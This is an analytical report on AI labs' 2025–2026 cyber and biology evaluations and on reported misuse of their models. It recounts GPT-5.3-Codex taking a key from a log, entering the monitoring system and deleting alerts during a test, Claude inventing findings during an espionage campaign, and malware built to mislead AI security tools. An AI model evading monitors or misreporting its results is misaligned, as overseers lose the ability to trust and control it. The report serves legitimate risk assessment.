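Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tested the same models for OpenAI and reached a different result in November. It found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about as good at hacking as GPT-5, or slightly worse. Both models solved 17 of 18 easy challenges. GPT-5 solved 11 of 17 medium challenges and one of six hard ones, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved nine medium challenges and no hard ones. Irregular concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker and showed no sign that it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

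The models differed by only two medium challenges and one hard one, a gap small enough to be chance. More surprisingly, Irregular did not find the large improvement that OpenAI had found, most likely because of compaction. Irregular had access to the software needed for compaction, but according to OpenAI it did not have time to experiment with it extensively, and its tests did not make full use of the feature.

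Irregular's next round of tests supports this explanation. In December it tested GPT-5.2-Codex with compaction switched on and a much higher limit on the turns, or steps, the model could take.

| Model | Conditions | Simulated network attacks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evading detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August) | 50 turns per challenge | 49% | 35% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November) | Limited use of compaction | 37% | 41% | 43% |
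| GPT-5.2-Codex (December) | Up to 1,000 turns, with compaction; medium and hard challenges only | 79% | 80% | 49% |

The success rates for network attacks and for exploiting flaws roughly doubled between November and December, even though Irregular had left out the easy challenges. Both the model and the test conditions had changed, and the table alone cannot show which mattered more. But in OpenAI's own tests, which used compaction for both models, GPT-5.2-Codex was only slightly better than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on CVE-Bench and passed one fewer range scenario. Because the two models performed so similarly there, most of the increase in Irregular's results probably came from letting the model work for longer, which suggests that the November test underestimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

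Longer memory helped much less with evading detection, where the success rate rose from 43% to 49%. An attacker who wants to stay hidden gains little from trying hundreds of commands, because each one may leave a trace. METR also had access to compaction when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on long tasks related to AI research and autonomy, and did not find that compaction made the model significantly better.

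Irregular also calculated the average cost of a success by dividing the total price of using GPT-5.2-Codex by the number of successful runs, so the figures include the cost of failures. The average was $5.90 for exploiting flaws, $17.90 for evasion and $32.80 for network attacks. At these prices, a low success rate would not deter an attacker who can fail without getting caught.

GPT-5.2-Codex did much worse on CyScenarioBench, another of Irregular's tests, where it solved none of the challenges. The test requires a model to plan and carry out an attack in several stages, choose between routes, obey constraints and recover from unexpected situations.

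Even without compaction, models could sometimes change their approach during an attack. In one of Irregular's August challenges, GPT-5 had to get a file from a computer on a small network. It attacked the computer directly and failed. It then read the activity logs on a shared server, worked out how the computer communicated with others, and got the file by posing as a server the computer trusted. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had not solved this challenge.

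### Google DeepMind's hard challenges

Google DeepMind studied real attacks to design its main cyber test and identified four skills that attackers need: gathering information, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. It then worked with an outside firm on 50 capture-the-flag challenges that tested these skills, including 12 hard ones meant for an experienced professional. Each covers a single difficult part of an attack, such as writing working attack code for a known flaw.

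Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the hard challenges, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models, but it solved two of the 11 by an unintended shortcut. Google DeepMind counted those two because its experts read the records of the attempts and decided that the model could probably have solved the challenges in the intended way. Even without them, the score would have been nine.

Google DeepMind tested its models under different conditions. It gave Gemini 3 Pro a web search tool, a tool for reading long files and more steps per attempt than earlier models had. A challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, and Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had 50. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over 2.5 Pro therefore cannot come from having more attempts, but some of it may come from better tools. The company said it cared more about measuring its newest model accurately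 than about keeping its tests comparable.

The starting point is also uncertain. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Deep Think had solved four of 12 hard challenges. The company had recently made a few challenges more realistic and therefore harder, which lowered older models' scores. The later figure of six covers the Gemini 2.5 models as a group, and some of them had two or four times as many attempts as Deep Think, which could explain the difference. By November, the number of solved challenges had nearly tripled from Deep Think's score, or nearly doubled from the later figure.

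Google DeepMind had expected this set to become too easy for models, so it worked with the same firm on the 13 simulations of complete attacks that Gemini 3 Pro failed. Each simulation might require a model to gather information, exploit a flaw, map the network it has entered and then exploit another flaw.

A complete attack is much harder than its parts, because it fails if any stage fails. A model that gets through each of four stages half the time would complete only about 6% of its attempts. Given ten attempts at each challenge, the fewest Google DeepMind used in any of its tests, it would still complete almost half of such challenges at least once. Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero out of 13 therefore suggests a serious weakness in at least one stage, or in connecting the stages. The company called these results preliminary and did not report how far the model got in each challenge, so the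 score doesn't show whether it failed early or came close to finishing.

Outside testers found a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some well-defined jobs, such as using standard tools and doing simple analysis of compiled programs, but it still had difficulty with hard tasks.

### Anthropic's results

Anthropic also tested its models, although it had no cyber threshold. Its challenges covered web applications, encryption, attacks on remote servers, analysis of compiled programs and attacks across networks. In May, Anthropic gave each model up to 30 attempts per challenge. Claude Opus 4 solved 23 of 29 easy challenges, but 5 of 15 medium ones and 3 of 14 hard ones. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 25 in total, compared with 31 for Opus 4.

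The two models each solved 22 (56%) of the 39 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four competitions. The small gap between the models in hacking fits Anthropic's decision in May to treat them differently because of biology.

Claude's Cybench results improved greatly later in the year. In November Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60% of single attempts on average and Claude Opus 4.5 in 82%. Opus 4.5 thus did better with one attempt than Opus 4 had with up to 30. Anthropic used a subset of the challenges each time, so the comparison is not exact, but small differences in the selection are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The improvement is the clearest sign in Anthropic's results that Claude had become more reliable at hacking.

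Cybench is a collection of separate exercises. Anthropic considered network challenges a better indicator of catastrophic risk because they cover an attack from the first search for weaknesses to the theft of data. The evidence from these challenges is thin. In May, Opus 4 solved two of four, which Anthropic described as the first time a Claude model had solved a network challenge without special help. Anthropic used the same sentence about Opus 4.5 in November. The two models can't both have been first, so the November statement doesn't establish a new milestone.

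The most realistic test Anthropic described in May used three simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers, developed with Carnegie Mellon University. Claude Opus 4 attacked them using software that experts had designed to organise such attacks. It generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, but Anthropic gave no scores. In November Anthropic still called the test a key indicator but did not list it among its tests for Opus 4.5.

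Anthropic found no catastrophically risky cyber capabilities in May or November. In November it also said it had been improving Claude's ability to detect, disrupt and prevent cyberattacks. OpenAI was doing similar work with Aardvark, a tool then in private testing that searched software for flaws and suggested repairs. Aardvark had already found previously unknown flaws in open-source programs.

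Defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it. Through this work on defence, the companies were therefore deliberately improving skills that their danger tests measured. Higher scores meant that models could do more for both groups, but they did not measure which group would benefit more.

### Whether the companies kept moving the goalposts

The companies often responded to rising scores by making their tests harder. OpenAI removed trivial hacking exercises in July and expanded its cyber range from two scenarios to five in August. In November it added four more scenarios and stopped reporting the high school and collegiate challenges, and in December it added another two scenarios. Google DeepMind retired an older set of cyber tests after Deep Think solved 73 of 76 easy challenges, all 13 medium ones and three of 13 hard ones. When Gemini 3 Pro solved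 almost all the hard challenges in the remaining set, the company relied on the new set of complete attacks to conclude that the model was below its cyber threshold.

OpenAI said that excelling at all three of its tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. One objection is that, under this rule, no test result could have forced the company to give that rating. If a model passes every test a company has, the company should either raise the model's rating or find a better test before releasing it.

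OpenAI's reason was that its tests left out too much for even a perfect score to be conclusive. Its Safety Advisory Group recommended harder cyber tests and more effort to bring out a model's full ability when outsiders test it.

Replacing an easy test is reasonable, because a test that every new model passes can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Changing the test also doesn't change the threshold. The companies define their thresholds in words, and the tests are only evidence about whether a model meets the definition. The harder tests did reveal weaknesses. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of 13 full attacks, GPT-5.2-Codex solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, and no OpenAI model passed the hardest range scenario.

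Later results from the UK government's AI Security Institute also support the companies' view that their 2025 models could not yet carry out long attacks on their own. The institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), no model had completed it before Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which succeeded in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two of ten. GPT-5.5 had beaten Mythos on a range of capture-the-flag tasks but did no better on the long attack, which is another reason not to judge a model's ability to run a whole operation by its score on separate exercises.

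The stronger criticism is that OpenAI did not make clear what results would meet its threshold for potentially High capability. It wrote that the November model's results fell short of that threshold, which it described as "sustained consistency". Outsiders cannot tell whether a 90% or 99% success rate on CVE-Bench would have met it. A company could answer this criticism by publishing, before it tests a model, the results that would lead it to raise the rating.

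Consistency is also a questionable requirement for some kinds of crime. It matters to an attacker who wants to stay inside one well-guarded network for months, since a single mistake could reveal the intrusion, but much less to a criminal who attacks 1,000 small companies and makes money if 50 of the attacks work. OpenAI argued that past attacks causing severe harm had all required consistency, but those attacks were carried out by people, who are expensive to employ. If attempts cost a few dollars each, an unreliable attacker could cause serious damage by making many of them.

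Failing a test also doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability being tested. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its cyber scores were probably lower bounds, because better software around a model or better prompting could raise them substantially. Irregular's results later in the year are an example. A company that relies on a failed test to keep a model below High needs to be confident that the tester brought out the model's full ability, which Irregular had not been able to do in November.

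### How the cyber results compare with biology

OpenAI tested the same models in both fields, which allows a rough comparison. Their biology scores changed much less than their cyber scores over the same months. SecureBio found in August that GPT-5 scored 41.4% on its virology test, almost the same as o3's 42.0%. In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77% on OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge, the highest of any OpenAI model but just below the experts' consensus score of 80%. GPT-5.2-Codex scored four points lower in December. Every model remained below the median scientist at correcting faulty procedures.

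This supports the claim that OpenAI's models were advancing faster in cyber capability than in biology, but the choice of models exaggerates the difference. Both Codex models are specialised for programming, which is much closer to hacking than to virology. The biology tests also left less room for improvement, since models were already near or above expert level on several of them.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives an outside measure of models' abilities in both fields by comparing them with people at different levels of training. By that measure, models were more capable in biology than in cyber, although their cyber abilities had improved quickly from a lower starting point.

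The institute's findings are more independent than the companies' own because it does not sell the models or decide whether to release them. But comparing models with experts does not show whether biology or cyber is more dangerous. A model can carry out a hacking task itself but needs a person to do laboratory work, so cyber could be closer to practical harm even though models score higher on biology tests.

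## Misuse the companies reported in 2025

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reported that hackers had used their models. In the most serious incident, an espionage campaign, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In most of the other cases, people used the models to do familiar things faster. No reported case came close to a catastrophe. The companies published no cases of biological misuse, but this is only weak evidence that nobody attempted it.

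### Two campaigns run with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, helped during live break-ins, wrote malware and sorted the stolen records. It analysed victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic wrote that some were higher. The criminal gave Claude written instructions on preferred methods, but Anthropic found that Claude made some decisions itself, such as which data to take. Anthropic did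 not estimate Claude's share of the work or how often it made mistakes.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, attributes a campaign the company detected in mid-September to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into "a handful" of them.

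People chose the targets and built the software that coordinated several copies of Claude. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to a spy. It waited for a person's approval before exploiting a flaw, before using stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and before the final removal of data. In a shorter summary under the same title, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six such decisions per target. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

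Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. For example, it reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check all its findings, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic based its estimate of 80 to 90% on the pace, volume and pattern of activity it observed. It could see only the group's use of Claude, so it knew little about how much time people spent building their software or checking results elsewhere. The human share may therefore have been larger than 10 to 20%.

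The estimate also doesn't measure uplift. Software can do nearly all the work of a task without being capable of sophisticated hacking, as ordinary scanning software does when it checks thousands of computers for known flaws. To measure uplift, Anthropic would have needed to know how many of the 30 organisations the same group could have broken into without Claude and how long that would have taken, and it published no such comparison.

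Anthropic called the November case an escalation from the August one, in which people had directed Claude much more closely. But the August attacker was a criminal with a coding agent, while the November attacker was a well-resourced group that had built its own attack software, so the increase in autonomy could be due as much to the group's engineering as to any improvement in Claude.

### New abilities or faster versions of old ones

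In January, Google's threat intelligence group found hackers linked to China, North Korea, Iran, Russia and more than a dozen other countries using Gemini. According to Fortune (2025), Gemini helped them do research, create malicious content and plan how to avoid detection, but they had not managed to develop a new method of attack with it.

OpenAI similarly concluded that attackers were adding its models to their existing methods. Its June report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), covered ten cases, including scams, influence campaigns, deceptive employment schemes and cyber threats. In the October edition, OpenAI described three hacking operations run by Russian-, Korean- and Chinese-speaking users. It found "no evidence of new tactics" and no sign that its models had given attackers novel offensive capabilities.

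The Chinese-speaking group, for example, used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in several languages and to debug its tools, which made its work faster and its wording more natural. But access to a strong model did not make it a sophisticated attacker. It discussed with ChatGPT the details of encrypting its communications, then protected them with a simple fixed key.

OpenAI wrote that the Russian-speaking developer had used its models only to help write attack tools, not to run them. Much of what the users asked for also had legitimate uses, and OpenAI could not check what they did with it outside ChatGPT. Anthropic, however, found Claude operating inside victims' networks. Anthropic believed its cases probably reflected how attackers were using all leading models, but OpenAI's report doesn't support this. The products may explain some of the difference, because a coding agent can run commands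 itself, while a chatbot's user has to run the code.

In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) stated that attackers were no longer using AI only to be more productive, and had begun "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". The group listed five malicious programs with AI features, three of which it had observed in real operations.

PROMPTFLUX, the most inventive of the five, was designed to have Gemini rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Its author had disabled this function, and Google found that the program could not yet compromise a network. The Russian state-backed group APT28 did use PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. It queries a language model for commands that gather information about a computer and copy its documents, then runs them. This method is new, but a programmer could have written the same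 commands into the malware beforehand. A third program, FRUITSHELL, merely carried text meant to mislead AI-based security tools.

Google also found state-backed hackers using Gemini at every stage of their operations. It compared the activity of one group, which it linked to China, to its January findings about productivity. But Gemini had also helped that group work on cloud systems it did not know well, which is a little more than helping it work faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers the last three months of 2025, again reported productivity gains, in reconnaissance, deception and malware development.

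Whether these abilities count as new depends on whether they are new to the world or new to the person using them. OpenAI asked whether its models gave attackers anything they could not have got from public sources. Anthropic's August report describes a seller in Britain who offered ransomware packages for $400 to $1,200 and, in Anthropic's judgement, could not have written the encryption without Claude. Experienced programmers had been writing such software for years, so it would not count as new by OpenAI's test, but Claude greatly extended what this seller could do. In the same report, a skilled Chinese group used Claude throughout a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases, and Claude probably helped the group mostly by saving it time.

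The 2025 reports are good evidence that AI made existing kinds of attack cheaper and let less skilled people carry out some of them. The only kind of attack in the reports that was even partly new to security experts was malware that queries a model while it runs.

### The dispute over the November report

Many security researchers distrusted Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign. They mainly complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as web addresses and file fingerprints, that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections", CyberScoop reported. An offensive security specialist known as djnn, quoted by The Stack, pointed out that Anthropic had not named the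 tools, explained what information the attackers took or told defenders how to recognise an AI agent in their networks.

Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun had a stake in the issue because Meta published open models. The researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff" in a BleepingComputer article archived by the AI Incident Database. The Stack recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, had claimed that a Claude model could find complex vulnerabilities in source code. Another researcher then showed that the model had apparently invented both a flaw and its repair.

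The researcher known as the Grugq questioned the attribution too, asking why Chinese hackers would need an American model if China was doing so well in AI. This is a weak objection, since OpenAI had already reported Chinese-speaking hackers using ChatGPT, some of whom were also looking into the Chinese model DeepSeek. But outsiders had little evidence with which to judge Anthropic's "high confidence" that a state was behind the campaign. MITRE's public catalogue of cyberattacks lists the campaign under a "likely China nexus" group, but the entry closely follows Anthropic's account, so it adds little independent confirmation.

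Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators of compromise with others. Anthropic had also written that it notified the authorities and the affected organisations. BleepingComputer asked for technical information but got no answer. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had claimed that Claude made thousands of requests per second to show that no human team could have kept up. The corrected version says Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second.

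Beaumont's point about ordinary techniques is consistent with Anthropic's account. Anthropic wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and did its own programming to connect them to Claude. The company claimed that the new element was an AI operating the tools. If that is right, one team could attempt many more such attacks, though existing defences might still stop them, as Beaumont argued.

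The missing indicators are a more serious problem, although publishing them would have settled only part of the dispute. Victims could have confirmed that someone broke into their systems and which tools the intruder used, but not that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The evidence for that is in Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic did not announce any outside review of them. It is plausible that a real campaign used Claude, and this fits what OpenAI and Google had seen of state-backed hackers, but Anthropic is the only source for how autonomously Claude worked.

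### What the companies reported about biology

Anthropic's August report covers hacking, fraud and North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep jobs at foreign technology companies. Its November report covers a single espionage campaign. OpenAI sorted its October cases into cyber operations, scams, abuses linked to authoritarian governments and covert influence campaigns. Google's threat intelligence group wrote about hackers. None of these reports covers biology, but the omission doesn't show that the companies looked for biological misuse and found none.

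Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presented five biological cases in September 2026. It said that, to the company's knowledge, "no private company, AI or otherwise, has yet shared evidence" that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. By that account, no company had shared such evidence in 2025.

Those five cases show why a company might have had nothing to report in 2025 even if its models were being misused. The users were working scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and Anthropic did not assert that any of them intended harm. One spent weeks planning research on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such research can help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it can also help someone create a dangerous strain. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this research on its stronger models, so the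 scientist used weaker ones, starting with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released in May 2025 without ASL-3 protections. Anthropic judged that the model gave limited help, most of it clerical.

In two other cases, involving toxins and venoms, the classifiers let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed them, like its 2025 classifiers, to stop novices from making known weapons. A scientist working for a state could have used Claude for similar research in 2025 without being flagged.

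Specialists who saw the evidence before publication drew stronger conclusions from it than Anthropic did. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, Volz reported in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Klein was more cautious about one case, a plan to make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful at a military research institute. He told the newspaper that Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. Anthropic wrote that it regarded the cases as evidence that scientists linked to hostile states wanted its models and were prepared to hide their identities to get them, but not as evidence that biological threats aided by Claude were imminent.

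Intent can be unclear in cyber cases as well. In October OpenAI wrote that a meaningful share of threat activity fell into a "gray zone", where the same request could be innocent or abusive. But in some cases, such as those involving a ransom note, the intent is clear.

### Whether frequent attacks make cyber the nearer catastrophe

Companies would probably find many cyber cases and no biological ones even if their models were equally helpful in both fields, because hackers are far more numerous and their victims often notice the attack. People preparing a biological weapon have no victims until they use it. Suppose five people asked a company's model for help with such a weapon in a year, and the company had a one-in-ten chance of recognising each of them. It would have about a 59% chance of missing all five. If 5,000 criminals asked for help with hacking and the company had the same chance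 of recognising each of them, it would find about 500.

The companies undercount cyber misuse as well. APT28's malware sent its prompts to Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, so the attack would not have appeared in the records of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google's Gemini. An undercount is much less misleading, though, when it still includes hundreds of cases than when it includes none.

The damage in the reported cases was also far from catastrophic. If all 17 organisations in the August case had each paid $500,000, the criminal would have collected $8.5 million. Victims also lose working time and pay for repairs, but even losses 100 times as large would total $850 million, far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. The damage from espionage is harder to estimate in money. Anthropic found signs that the Chinese group had passed its access on to other teams for longer operations.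 Such access could later be used for sabotage, though Anthropic reported none.

The attackers also had little reason to want a catastrophe. Extortionists need victims who can still pay, and spies want to go unnoticed. These incidents show that capable people want AI for hacking and can put it to use. They are much weaker evidence about people who would shut down a power grid or a hospital network. Such people may be nearly as rare as those who want to release a pathogen.

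A better argument for treating the incidents as a warning about catastrophe is that cyberattacks can grow gradually. An attacker who succeeds against 17 organisations can learn from it and try 170, and software that breaks into a company to steal data can often be adapted to destroy that data. A biological attacker has few chances to practise like this. The August and November cases fit this argument because both involved small numbers of people attacking many organisations at once. Whether such growth would lead to a disaster or only to a lot of crime depends on how well the most important systems are defended, and the 2025 reports contain almost no evidence on that.

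At the time of this misuse, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rated their models below the level they considered dangerous in cyber, and Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyber. Some of the misuse did not need a leading model. PROMPTFLUX, for example, was set up to call Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from an earlier generation.

This does not mean the companies got their ratings wrong, because they had set their thresholds well above ordinary crime. The espionage campaign is harder to judge. Under OpenAI's April definition, a model can reach High by removing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. A shortage of skilled hackers is an obvious bottleneck, and Claude had automated most of a campaign against large technology companies and government agencies. But people approved each important step, Anthropic confirmed only a few break-ins, and Claude invented some of its results. OpenAI did not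 accept even occasional mistakes in a High model, so by its strict reading Claude would probably have stayed below High, even though a state-sponsored group had found it useful for the campaign.

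## What the companies predicted, and what happened in 2026

In 2025 Anthropic warned that an upcoming model might need its biological safeguards, and OpenAI predicted that upcoming models would reach its High capability level, first in biology and then in cyber. In each case the company released a model with the matching safeguards within about three months. OpenAI treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026, and in September it found that another had reached Critical, its top level. Its newest models in November were still at High in biology.

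| Statement | What followed | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, Anthropic: a coming model might need ASL-3 | 22 May 2025: Claude Opus 4 released under ASL-3, as a precaution | About three months |
| 18 June 2025, OpenAI: upcoming models will reach High in biology | 17 July 2025: ChatGPT agent treated as High, as a precaution | 29 days |
| November 2025, OpenAI: models will cross High in cyber "in the near future" | 5 February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High, as a precaution | About 11 weeks |
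| 10 December 2025, OpenAI: each new model could reach High in cyber | The same ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex | 57 days |
| 7 August 2026, OpenAI: Critical cyber capability cannot be ruled out in Astra | 1 September 2026: Astra judged to be Critical | 25 days |

### The biological forecasts

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it warned that a future model "might" need ASL-3. The warning showed outsiders what Anthropic was preparing for, but it is hard to score as a forecast because almost nothing could have proved it wrong. "Might" also allows for a model that doesn't need ASL-3, and Anthropic chose to release its next leading model under ASL-3 whether or not the tests showed that this was necessary.

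OpenAI went further, writing on 18 June 2025 that it expected upcoming models to reach its High capability level in biology, though it named no model and gave no date or probability. When it released ChatGPT agent 29 days later, it treated the model as High in biology.

The short interval makes the forecast less impressive. OpenAI was already running biological tests on its models during training, and a company four weeks from a launch probably knows roughly how its product scores. The June post was therefore closer to advance notice than a prediction. It also made a stronger claim than the July decision, which was only a precaution.

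The post is stronger as a record of how OpenAI prepared. OpenAI had already put early versions of its biological safeguards on o3, a model it rated below High, and had used that experience to fix problems in how its staff reviewed suspicious conversations. It had also found that most people skilled at defeating a model's safeguards could not tell whether a biological answer was dangerous, and that most biologists did not know how to defeat the safeguards, so it paired them for the most sophisticated tests. A company that began this work only after a model had reached High would have had to delay the release or go ahead before the work was done.

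### The February ruling on cyber

OpenAI made its first cyber forecast in November 2025, when it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The December post added that OpenAI was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" High. This was a planning assumption, so no test result could have contradicted it. GPT-5.2-Codex, released the same month, did not reach High.

In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated a launch as High in cyber for the first time, using the same reasoning as it had for biology. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but it could not rule this out because the model had passed the mark on all three of OpenAI's main cyber tests.

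The model improved more on some of those tests than on others. It only matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional-level hacking exercises. It succeeded in 90% of attempts on CVE-Bench, the test of real flaws in web applications, compared with 87% for the older model. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three runs out of 102.

The clearest gain was on the cyber range, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the scenario with an unstable connection. Another scenario required it to detect that a server was running altered software, find a copy of that software and work out how to attack it. Earlier models had done this only when testers gave them part of the answer.

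But OpenAI had added four scenarios for this release. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 10 of the 11 older scenarios, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had rated below High in November, passed nine.

The model also found weaknesses in the tests. In a scenario about evading detection, it set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used the key to enter the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI fixed the flaw and recorded the scenario as a failure. The same result in a real network would be a success for an attacker, so the pass rate may understate what the model could do.

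Irregular found much less evidence of a new level of ability. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of its simulated network attacks, 72% of its tasks on finding and exploiting flaws, and 53% of its evasion tasks. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High, scored 100%, 80% and 53%. Irregular ran the two models with different software, so the comparison is rough. GPT-5.3-Codex failed every challenge in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks.

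A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), dated 5 March, introduced the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. GPT-5.4 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's own range, passing 11 of the 15 scenarios. But in outside testing on CyScenarioBench, it solved five of 11 challenges, where a GPT-5.2 model had solved one. Its average success rate there was only 11%, but it could sometimes finish the kind of long operation that the models of 2025 had failed to finish. In hindsight, the February precaution looks better justified than it did on the evidence OpenAI published at the time.

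The ruling also partly addresses the complaint that no test result could oblige OpenAI to rate a model High. In February the company still held that excelling on all three tests was not enough, but it called the required scores "canary thresholds" and applied the safeguards once a model had passed them all. It still did not publish the thresholds. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High for lack of consistency, but that model and its successor scored only three percentage points apart on CVE-Bench, OpenAI's test of consistency.

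### High did not mean the same restrictions

OpenAI restricted cyber help less than biological help at the same rating. It had said it would train its models to give the public high-level explanations of biology but withhold step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting that a novice could misuse. With GPT-5.3-Codex, anyone who logged in could use the advanced cyber abilities by default. OpenAI monitored their use, sent some risky requests to a less capable model, and required people who often did high-risk work to verify their identity through a new programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. It had promised such a programme in December.

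The difference follows from who uses the models. OpenAI had said that no system could fully prevent cyber misuse without severely hampering defenders. The policy makes sense if defenders gain more than attackers. But it also means that treating cyber as High burdened OpenAI's ordinary customers less than treating biology as High did, and a company may be more willing to take a precaution when the burden is small.

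### From High to Critical

OpenAI treated its next generation, GPT-5.6, as High in both biology and cyber. It called the models a meaningful step up in cyber but rated them below Critical. The two stronger versions, Sol and Terra, could find flaws and produce pieces of the code needed to exploit them, but could not carry out whole attacks on their own.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before. It compared the situation with June 2025, when it had set out its biological safeguards as its models approached High capability. The comparison holds only partly, because OpenAI was writing about unnamed future models in 2025 but already had Astra and several days of test results when it made the 2026 announcement.

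On 1 September OpenAI went from taking precautions to making a finding, and *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too. During the test it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which OpenAI began disclosing to V8's maintainers.

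Experts then directed Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks, one of which broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer.

OpenAI's definition of Critical can be met in two ways, one of which requires such attacks on "many" hardened critical systems. The examples in the post cover browser software and one operating system, which is fewer than "many" suggests. Still, these are among the most heavily defended programs in common use, and a model that can break them can probably break a lot of other software.

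The best outside support for OpenAI's ratings comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests in AISI’s Most Challenging Cyber* (2026), the institute tested whether models could mount novel attacks on a hardened corporate network. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, failed every test. GPT-6 Astra, the released version of the model OpenAI had rated Critical, completed 11 tests before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated Critical, completed all 12.

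OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and a *Safety overview* (2026) on 3 September, two days after announcing the finding. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and it first gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work. Because the Critical level requires protection during development too, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers the company's own use of the model. OpenAI encrypted stored versions of Astra, monitored all the model's work with software tools and tested its alignment before letting staff use it widely.

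### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's forecasts are harder to compare with what happened in 2026, because the company changed its policy during the year. A complete rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February. The new version requires the company to publish safety goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models together. Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May. The last revised the capability threshold for producing novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern".

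In November 2025 Anthropic was finding it harder to show that Claude was below the company's upper biological threshold. Any assessment of whether the predicted difficulty arose has to account for the change in the policy as well as changes in the models.

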